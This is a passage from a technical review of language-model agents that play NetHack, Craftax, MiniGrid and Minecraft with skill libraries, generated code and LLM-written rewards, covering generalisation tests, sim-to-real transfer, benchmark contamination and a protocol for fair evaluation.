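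All of these agents died or got stuck early in the dungeon. GPT-5, the best of them, reached 4.64% progression with skills. It did better on seven small levels built from NetHack's rules, where skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. On one level, where the agent has to find a wand and kill a monster with it, success rose from 28% to 97%.

Giving the models primitive actions as well as skills made little difference to their average progress but more than doubled the cost. Six of the 14 models progressed slightly further with both, but Gemma 3 12B's progress fell from 0.89% with skills alone to 0.13% with both.

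### Removing skills from the library

The researchers tested whether primitive actions make up for missing skills by dividing the library into five families (exploration, combat, doors and terrain, items, and food and recovery) and removing one at a time. Gemma 4 31B played 64 games in each condition, with and without primitive actions.

Removing a family of skills generally did less damage when the agent also had primitive actions. Losing the exploration skills hurt most in both conditions. This was almost certain for the agent with only skills, because that family includes the skills for using stairs. The test also removes many related skills at once, whereas a real library is more likely to lack a single skill that nobody thought of.

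Two of GPT-5's games show gaps of this smaller kind. In one, the character was in a vault, a closed room full of gold, and a guard demanded that it drop its gold. CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold. GPT-5 called `explore`, which took no steps, and the guard repeated the demand. GPT-5 then used two primitive commands to drop all 650 gold pieces, walked east along the exit corridor and called `explore` again.

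In the other game, GPT-5 tried to use the skill `fight_ranged` to attack a gas spore, a monster that explodes when it dies, from a distance. The skill returned a message that the character had no ranged weapon. GPT-5 then selected a javelin from the inventory, threw it with primitive commands and killed the monster. Afterward it walked to its weapons and called `pickup_weapon`. The library had the right skill, but it apparently failed to detect the javelin. Primitive actions can therefore make up for a buggy skill as well as a missing one.

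The researchers selected these examples, and they don't know how often such recoveries happen. Even in the vault game, GPT-5 wasted time opening and cancelling unrelated menus and walking north and back before it dropped the gold. A model with both kinds of action has to recognise when no skill fits, and GPT-5 sometimes did so too late.

### Training with skills and primitive actions

The researchers also trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, to choose actions in NetHack. They used PPO, with the change in the game's score as the reward. The table shows the deepest dungeon level reached before training and after 264 updates.

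| Actions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 1.08 → 1.46 | 1.17 → 1.54 | 0.38 |
| Skills | 2.48 → 4.85 | 2.45 → 5.51 | 2.72 |
| Both | 1.48 → 4.80 | 1.81 → 4.97 | 3.24 |

Agents with only skills gained 7.2 times as much as agents with only primitive actions, and agents with both gained 8.6 times as much. The agents with both gained the most because they started lower, and they still finished slightly behind the agents with only skills.

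These ratios are much smaller on the study's other measures. By the same calculation, the gain in progression was only about 1.5 times as large with skills as with primitive actions, and the gain in score about 1.7 times as large. The agents with primitive actions probably learned to fight and gain experience near the start of the dungeon without learning to go deeper.

The comparison also gave every agent the same number of decisions per update. One skill can take many steps, so the agents with skills played through more of the game. They still performed better when the researchers compared the agents by hours of training.

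Llama still fell back on primitive actions after training. In its median game with both kinds of action, skills rose from 41% to 78% of all calls, while primitive actions fell from 33% to 20%. Invalid answers became much rarer.

### Fixed code or a language model at every choice

CodeHack's language model can read the guard's demand and change its plan, but this requires a call to the model at every choice. In MaestroMotif, a language model writes the sequencing code before the game starts, so the code can react only to situations it already covers.

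A program written by a language model can play better than a model that chooses each move during the game. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a complete program for each of 16 one-player text games. It revised each program an average of 89 times, using feedback on illegal moves and the final reward. The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2, which used a high reasoning setting and chose every move during play.

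GPT-5.2 did better than the programs on five of the games, worse on three and the same on eight, so neither was clearly better overall. But testing GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost about $640, while the programs cost almost nothing to run once written. The programs choose moves rather than skills. Lou and colleagues did not try the method on two-player games, which they considered much harder.

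*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes NetPlay, an early NetHack agent in which GPT-4 chooses from a list of ready-made skills. The paper compares it with a simple program written to imitate its behaviour, which uses the same kind of skills and follows seven rules, such as "fight nearby enemies" and "eat when hungry". GPT-4 averaged a score of 285 over 20 games and the rules averaged 250 over 100 games, a small difference given how much scores varied between games. A much more elaborate hand-written program, autoascend, averaged 11,342.

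GPT-4 also got stuck in loops like the one at the blocked door. When a shopkeeper stood in its way, the game prompted it to confirm an attack. GPT-4 cancelled, tried to walk past and got the same prompt again. In another game, its pet had taken a dagger, but a bug kept the dagger in the description of the level. GPT-4 kept trying to pick it up, although the game's messages showed that it was gone. A live model can therefore repeat a useless call as persistently as a program if its information is wrong or it ignores the feedback.

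MaestroMotif's experiments don't show which method is better. In them, a language model reached the Gnomish Mines in only 0.1% of games, but it had to choose primitive actions. With CodeHack's skills, GPT-5 got there in 47% of games, close to MaestroMotif's 46%. The two systems had different skills and instructions, so the similar results are not evidence that the methods are equally good.

### Learning to choose from a model's suggestions

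A third possibility is to train a small network to choose, with a language model's suggestions as a starting point. Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin (2023), in *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents*, did this with skills they had already trained or programmed. At each choice, they gave GPT-3.5 the goal and the last two actions and asked a yes-or-no question about every skill, such as whether to unlock the green door. The answers shifted the network's probabilities:

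P(skill i) ∝ exp(zᵢ + λ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the network's score for skill i, and fᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of training, so the finished agent doesn't need the language model.

Suppose there are four skills, GPT-3.5 answers yes for one of them, and the untrained network scores them all equally. The suggested skill then has a probability of e / (e + 3) ≈ 48%, and each of the others has 17.5%, so the agent can still discover that a rejected skill works. The suggestion has less effect in a large library. With 78 skills, a single yes would raise a skill's probability from 1.3% to only 3.4%.

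On three MiniGrid tasks, this agent learned faster than hierarchical agents without suggestions, including one that received extra reward for completing subtasks. It performed about as well as an agent that always followed GPT-3.5's advice. Prakash and colleagues saved every answer from GPT-3.5 to avoid asking the same question twice. That works well in small tasks, but an agent in a more varied game would keep meeting combinations of goals and actions that had no saved answer.

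*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) used the language model only once. The model read 50 example games from TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting system, and wrote a Python function that splits such games into subgoals. One network learned to reach the subgoals and another learned to choose them. Both trained first by imitating the examples and then by reinforcement learning in a learned simulation of the game.

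SCOPE succeeded in 56% of games and took 3.0 seconds per game. ADaPT, an agent that consults GPT-3.5 during play, succeeded in 52% and took 164.4 seconds. ADaPT reached 58% with GPT-4o. However, SCOPE's speed depends on a lot of preparation, since the researchers generated 500,000 example games for it.

When Lu and colleagues replaced the chooser with a fixed list of achievable subgoals, success fell to 24%. The list could not adapt when the lower network missed a subgoal, whereas the trained chooser had learned to pick subgoals the network could reach. Sequencing code with if-statements can check what has happened, so it should do better than a fixed list, but only if its author included the right check.

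Training did not make up for bad suggestions in SCOPE. After the researchers swapped a quarter of the item names in the subgoals, success fell to 9%, compared with 28% for an agent without subgoals. In the method of Prakash and colleagues, the suggestions affect only the choice among working skills and fade during training, but in SCOPE they also define what the lower network learns to do.

A small language model can also be trained to choose skills. The CodeHack study first trained Llama and Qwen to imitate 1,024 games that Gemma 4 31B had played with skills, then trained them with PPO. Qwen reached a progression of 5.25%, about the same as the much larger GPT-5 reached without this training. Without the imitation step, Qwen reached 4.36%.

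| | Fixed generated code | Language model at every choice | Learned chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few cents to write, almost nothing to run | $0.59 per game on average in CodeHack | High for training, low afterwards |
| Speed | Immediate | Often seconds per choice | Fast if the network is small |
| Unforeseen situations | Needs a rewrite | Can react, but may repeat mistakes | Learns from those it meets in training |
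| Inspection | A person can read and test it | The model can write down its reasons, but they may be wrong | A person has to study its choices |

Fixed code is the best starting point for a task with known stages that an agent will repeat many times. A live model is more useful when situations vary and each attempt matters enough to justify running it. A learned chooser needs a reward and a lot of practice, but it can adapt to the skills' weaknesses.

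These methods can also be combined, with a program making the routine choices and calling a language model only when something goes wrong. CodeHack's message that a skill took no steps could trigger this call, and would have done so in the vault. The message would not appear at the blocked door, where `open_door` keeps moving until its time limit, so the program should also count repeated timeouts.

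### Writing a missing skill during play

When the skills are programs, a language model can write a new one whenever it needs one. The CodeHack researchers suggested this as a route to solving NetHack, though their own agents did not come close to solving it. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the model built its own interface to the game, including helper programs for tedious tasks, and that Kenny wrote none of the code.

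*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final dragon in just over 27 hours. They started with a standard programming library for controlling a player and wrote 2,783 programs, or about one every two and a half minutes per agent. Their characters died 605 times, but a Minecraft player can return after dying, and the agents could correct their code. A NetHack character has only one life, so a faulty new skill can end the game.

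Neither result separates the benefit of writing new code from the benefit of using a stronger model. Both agents wrote programs that could run immediately, whereas MaestroMotif's skills are trained networks. A missing skill would need a new reward, new conditions and another round of PPO before the agent could use it.

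## Testing on new tasks and under changed rules

Papers on generated code often claim that their methods generalise. "Generalise" can refer to at least four different results, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

| Claim | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | The trained skills | The task, with new sequencing code |
| Changed rules | The generated code, and sometimes the skills | The environment's rules, such as a recipe |
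| Breadth | The method of prompting and training | The domain, with fresh code and fresh training |
| Transfer to real robots | The trained policy | The world, from a simulator to a physical robot |

Working across many domains is the easiest to achieve, because the language model rewrites everything and the agent retrains for each domain. Recombining skills is harder, because the skills have to work in new orders and in states that were rare in their training.

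### Recombining trained skills

Klissarov and colleagues tested MaestroMotif on nine NetHack tasks without training the skills further. Three tasks require the agent to reach a place: the Gnomish Mines, the Delphi, or Minetown, a settlement deeper in the Mines. Three composite tasks combine several conditions. In "Level Up & Sell", for example, the agent must stay on the first level until it reaches experience level 4, find a shopkeeper and sell an item, and then survive another 300 steps.

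| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained on the task | PPO, trained on task reward and game score | Language model choosing every key press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | – | 0% |

Another method rewarded the agent according to how closely the game's text matched the task description. It reached the Mines in 3% of games and failed at the other five tasks. In the remaining three of the nine tasks, the agent is scored by its number of interactions with shopkeepers and altars, and MaestroMotif scored highest on all three.

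MaestroMotif's prompts contain a lot of advice about NetHack, which could explain its lead. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues gave the same information to two of the other methods. The language model that chose every key press also received MaestroMotif's generated sequencing code. Its success rate for the Mines rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and it still never reached the Delphi or Minetown. Motif's success rate did not change for the Mines and fell from 2% to 1.7% for the Delphi.

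Extra knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. But the control left out the composite tasks, and neither method received the trained skills, so the control can't show how much the skills contribute separately from the program that chooses among them.

The averages come from nine runs, which combine three separately trained sets of skills with three generated versions of the sequencing code. The runs are not independent, because those that use the same skills share the same weaknesses. If all the variation came from the skills, a standard error that treated the runs as independent would be about half its true size. The published standard error for the Mines is 1.7 points, and even if it were doubled, 46% would still be far above 9%.

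A bigger reservation is that the same people chose the skills and the tasks. They took most of the tasks from landmarks in a guide for NetHack players, a reasonable source, but all of them belong to the early game and suit the five skills well. None of the skills covers NetHack's puzzles in which the player pushes boulders into holes. The results show that MaestroMotif can recombine its skills to complete tasks they are suited to, but not how many of NetHack's tasks it could complete this way.

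The researchers also added a command that makes the agent eat or drink a random item it carries, because the standard set-up doesn't let it eat most of them. The trained agents in the table had the same command, so the comparison is fair, but the command may make "Discovery Hunger" easier than it would be for an agent that has to choose its own food.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran a cleaner test of recombination on a much smaller problem. In their system, AgentOWL, a language model writes short programs that predict what each skill will do, and the agent uses the predictions to explore. A simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a green one. Each block could start in any of four positions, which gives 16 layouts. The agent trained on 15 of them and then succeeded in all 100 attempts on the sixteenth. An agent without a hierarchy succeeded 96% of the time on the familiar layouts and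 73% on the new one.

The difference comes from the skills. One lifts the red block from any of its four positions, and another places it on the green block wherever that is. Each block's position in the new layout had appeared in training, but not in that combination. Since the researchers held out only one layout, some of the other agent's drop could come from that layout being harder. Holding out each of the 16 layouts in turn would show whether it does.

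The researchers also moved the starting point in the Atari game Private Eye. AgentOWL had already mastered three goals in the game, but from the new start it reached them in only 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. It then received one new skill, for walking back to the usual start, and reached all three every time. The old skills needed no retraining, but they worked reliably only after the new skill had brought the agent back there. The comparison agent, which failed at all three goals, did not receive the extra skill.

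### Changing the recipes

Zabounidis and colleagues tested SCALAR in Craftax-Classic by changing one crafting recipe at a time. The table shows how often the agent collected a diamond. In the middle column, SCALAR kept its old skill descriptions. In the last column, trajectory analysis could correct them using successful runs.

| Change | PPO | SCALAR, old descriptions | SCALAR with trajectory analysis |
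|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Table costs 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron pickaxe costs 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe costs 2 wood instead of 1 | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Iron sword costs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

A single extra piece of wood for the table almost eliminated success. The table comes early in the plan, and without it the agent can't make any of the tools that lead to the diamond. PPO hardly suffered from this change, probably because it has no plan that tells it to stop collecting wood at a fixed amount. (The paper's own planning example uses a table that costs 4 wood, which doesn't match the 2 given here.)

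SCALAR's more accurate estimates may have made it more fragile when the rules change. GPT-5's first estimates included surplus wood that could have covered a small increase in the amount required, but trajectory analysis removed it. A designer who expects the rules to change might keep some of the surplus.

The recovery from a 0.7% success rate at collecting diamonds is less surprising given that the analysis needs only about ten successful runs of the faulty skill. An agent must build a table before it can collect a diamond, so table-building succeeded at least 0.7% of the time. At that rate, ten successes take at most about 1,430 attempts on average, and SCALAR runs 1,024 games in parallel. The published results table gives only final success rates, so it doesn't show how much extra training the recovery took.

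The iron sword is a control, because the agent doesn't need one to mine a diamond. SCALAR's success rate was almost the same with and without the analysis, so a rule change irrelevant to the task did not affect the analysis. PPO's success rate unexpectedly fell from 34.8% to 3.1%, and Zabounidis and colleagues don't explain why. PPO was trained with rewards for every achievement, including the sword, so a sword that required more materials may have taken iron or time away from the pickaxe.

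All of these changes alter only amounts, so the order of the steps and the check for having a pickaxe stay the same. A rule that made the agent cool its iron in water before crafting would be a harder test, because GPT-5 would have to add a step that its descriptions don't contain.

Yao and colleagues instead changed what the agent had to avoid. Their agent delivered coffee and mail in a small grid-world office while avoiding plants, then moved to an office with a printer that it also had to avoid. It kept training there and eventually stopped breaking the rules.

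In the same experiments, an agent that first learned to deliver coffee and mail as separate tasks, then reused what it had learned for the combined task, broke the rules much less often than one that learned the combined task from scratch.

### New domains with fresh code

Researchers have tested rewards written by language models on many kinds of tasks. The template method of Yu and colleagues covered 17 robot tasks, Text2Reward covered 23 and Eureka 29. Other researchers have had language models write rewards for Minecraft, truck convoys and a racing game. Wang and colleagues used 13 environments, including two robot-arm tasks. On the easier one, one-shot rewards raised success from 65% to 77%, about the same as a hand-written reward (75%). On the harder one, refinement raised success from 6.5% to 12.8%.

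Applying "the same method" to new tasks in these studies often takes more human work than the phrase implies. When Wang and colleagues moved from grid worlds to simulated robots, they rewrote the prompt to favour rewards for getting closer to a target. The running and hopping tasks needed another prompt and a different diagnostic test. Papers that claim a method works broadly should report how many such changes were made, because anyone applying it to a new domain will have to make similar ones.

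Good results in one setting may not carry over even to a closely related one. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, compared several rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Instead of reward code, their language models wrote rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over a stretch of time. For a rule that the body's tilt must stay below a limit, the score at time t is

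ρ(t) = min over the last H steps of (limit − |tilt|)

If the limit is 0.3 radians and the largest recent tilt is 0.2, the score is 0.1. A single tilt of 0.4 lowers the score to −0.1 until that tilt is more than H steps old. The language model chose the form of each rule, and its numbers came from recordings of expert policies. A filter removed any rule that the expert policies broke more than half the time.

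The researchers trained one set of policies without prescribing a gait. For another set, the rewards required a walking trot at low speed, a trot at medium speed and a bound at high speed.

| Source of the reward | No prescribed gait | Prescribed gaits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from GPT-5.5 | Works at all tested speeds | Misses the commanded speed from 1.9 m/s |
| Rules from Qwen 3.6 | Fails from 1.6 m/s | Works at all tested speeds |
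| Text2Reward code from GPT-5.5 | Works at all tested speeds | Every run ends early from 1.9 m/s |

The ranking of the two models reversed when the gaits were added to the task, so neither model is consistently better at writing these rules. "Works" means only that the robot stays up and its average speed is within 15% of the command. Two of the policies that worked without a prescribed gait bounced up and down at 0.3 m/s, which would be undesirable in a real robot. With prescribed gaits, the Qwen policy kept the right speed throughout but used the wrong gait at several of the lower speeds.

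The robots were trained on speed commands up to 1.9 m/s and tested up to 2.1 m/s, so the test also went slightly beyond the training range. The policy trained on the standard hand-written reward lost accuracy only at the two speeds above that range, while three of the policies trained on generated rewards stayed accurate there. But the failures that began at 1.6 or 1.9 m/s started within the training range.

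### From simulation to real robots

All of those runs were in simulation. A policy that works there can fail on a physical robot because the simulator's friction, motor strength and sensor readings never exactly match the robot's. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, or training under many random values in the hope that their range includes the real ones. Atasever and colleagues, for instance, varied the friction between 0.6 and 1.4.

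DrEureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to have a language model choose the ranges for the random values as well. GPT-4 first wrote the reward function, with instructions to keep the motion safe, and then chose the ranges. The trained policies ran on real hardware, and in the best-known demonstration a four-legged robot walked on top of a yoga ball.

Reward code runs only during training, so it can read exact positions from the simulator. Hierarchical systems also need initiation functions, termination functions and sequencing code, which must run both during training and on the robot, where cameras and other sensors have to supply the symbolic state.

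*RoboStep* (2026) deals with part of this problem. The researchers rebuilt four real scenes in a simulator and trained policies with a reward for each step of the task. They then ran the policies in the real scenes without demonstrations or further training on the robot. A vision-language model periodically identified which step the robot had reached from camera images and passed the step number to the policy.

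Policies given the step number did better on all four tasks than policies without it. On the hardest task, a precise insertion, the policy without the step number failed in every real trial. Both versions did clearly worse on the real robot than in simulation, which the paper attributes to errors in perception, calibration and physics. The comparison also suggests that a termination test that is trivial in a simulator may need a separate, fallible model on a robot.

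In *MimicAgent* (2026), a language model writes a program for the motion rather than for the reward. The program produces a rough reference movement for a four-legged robot, unit tests check it, and the model revises the program up to three times. A policy then learns to copy the movement. Its reward sums terms of the form exp(−k·e), where e is the distance from the reference, plus penalties that protect the hardware.

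This prevents the model from writing a reward for walking in circles, although the model can still write a bad reference movement. In preparation for real hardware, a first policy trains with the robot's exact heading, which is available only in simulation, and a second policy learns to work without it.

MaestroMotif and SCALAR have not faced any of these difficulties, because their experiments took place entirely in games.

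### Whether the models have seen the tests

Text about NetHack, MiniGrid and Minecraft is common on the internet, and so are many reward functions for standard robot tasks. A language model may therefore do well on a familiar benchmark by reproducing answers from its training data. Eureka's script removed the existing reward from the source code given to GPT-4, but the reward could still have been in GPT-4's training data. The training data of models from 2025 and 2026 could also include the rewards that Text2Reward and Eureka published in 2023.

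In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined reports that Qwen2.5 improved at well-known maths tests even when trained on random or incorrect rewards. They found signs that the model had already seen the tests. On new problems that it couldn't have seen, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. By analogy, researchers could credit a reward-writing method with knowledge that the model already had.

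MaestroMotif is designed to use what the language model already knows about NetHack, and its prompt for judging observations begins by asking for that knowledge. Knowing that shopkeepers buy items, for example, would help in any version of the game. This prior knowledge becomes a problem when someone uses the results to predict how well the method will work in a company's private simulator, about which the model knows nothing.

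Some mistakes suggest that the models relied more on general knowledge of similar games than on memory of the benchmarks. GPT-5 gave Minecraft's recipe for an iron pickaxe instead of Craftax's, and Claude Haiku sometimes misread MiniGrid's action numbers, although the library is public. The models may still have memorized other parts of the benchmarks.

A direct test of whether the model relies on recognising the task would rename the objects in it, and none of the main experiments on MiniGrid, Craftax or NetHack did this. SCALAR's test with altered recipes comes close, but the objects kept their names. Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of events, such as picking up an object, from both the prompt and the data given to the reward code. Success changed by about two percentage points on DoorKey-8×8 and rose from 55% to 87% on KeyCorridor, though with five seeds and newly written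 functions in each case. The method evidently doesn't depend on those descriptions, but the model could still recognise the task without them.

For DoorKey, a designer could compare four versions:

| Version | What a drop in success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Key and door, standard rules | (baseline) |
| Card and gate, with the action numbers shuffled | The model relied on remembered MiniGrid code |
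| Two invented words | The model relied on the everyday meaning of "key" and "door" |
| Key and door, but the door opens only after the agent puts the key down in front of it | The model followed the usual rule instead of the description |

The card-and-gate version is the most useful for spotting memorised code, because it keeps the everyday meaning but removes the benchmark's own vocabulary. A drop in performance with invented words would be less worrying, since most real projects have variables with sensible names. The last version changes the rules, so it needs a check that the task hasn't become harder to learn, for example by training on a hand-written reward under both the original and changed rules.

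### A protocol for judging a claim

A convincing test of recombination would use tasks that the designers of the skills didn't choose. Someone else could draw them at random from a list of NetHack achievements after training. Any task that can't be completed with the skills should count as a failure. The test should also limit the advice in each prompt, because a user with a new task might not know hints such as the one about finding food in the "Discovery Hunger" prompt.

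The test also needs several samples of generated code. Take Wang and colleagues' figures for DoorKey-8×8: a standard deviation of 47 points, with 96% of the variance coming from the choice of reward function. With F functions and N training runs in total, the standard error of the average is roughly

47 × √(0.96/F + 0.04/N)

| How to spend 25 training runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 function, 25 seeds | 46 points |
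| 5 functions, 5 seeds each | 21 points |
| 25 functions, 1 seed each | 9 points |

Running a single function with 25 seeds would give results that look very consistent but show almost nothing about the next function the model writes. SCALAR's results may have this weakness because Zabounidis and colleagues set GPT-5's temperature to 0, which makes its answers as repeatable as possible. Their five seeds therefore probably show little of the variation between different sets of descriptions. Atasever and colleagues did 20 test runs per speed, which likewise measure how steadily a trained policy walks, not how much another set of generated rules would differ.

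Results should also include code that fails to run, because an average over only the successful runs would make a method look more reliable than it is. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 29 invalid revisions before it had valid code for every run.

Every method should get the same amount of training, counting the runs used to find the reward. With 4,500 episodes, the full budget of the refinement method, PPO on the sparse reward alone reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor, so extra training can't explain the refinement method's gains on those tasks. On Hopper, the same check reversed the conclusion, because the original refinement method reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for the default reward with the same number of episodes. For systems that reuse skills, the budget should include the training of the skills, divided by the number of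 tasks that use them.

The other methods also need the same information and the same care. Klissarov and colleagues' control is a good model for providing the same information. Atasever and colleagues used the same training algorithm, network and simulator for all the learned policies, but the numbers in their rules were fitted to expert recordings, while GPT-5.5 itself had to choose the numbers in the Text2Reward code. They also picked the window length H for each language model from five candidates, based on how well the policies performed.

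Tuning can affect results as much as the choice of method. Wang and colleagues tested random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. With a bonus weight of 0.1, it solved the small DoorKey task in about 13% of episodes, far fewer than PPO with no bonus. Lowering the weight to 0.01 raised its success rate to 100%.
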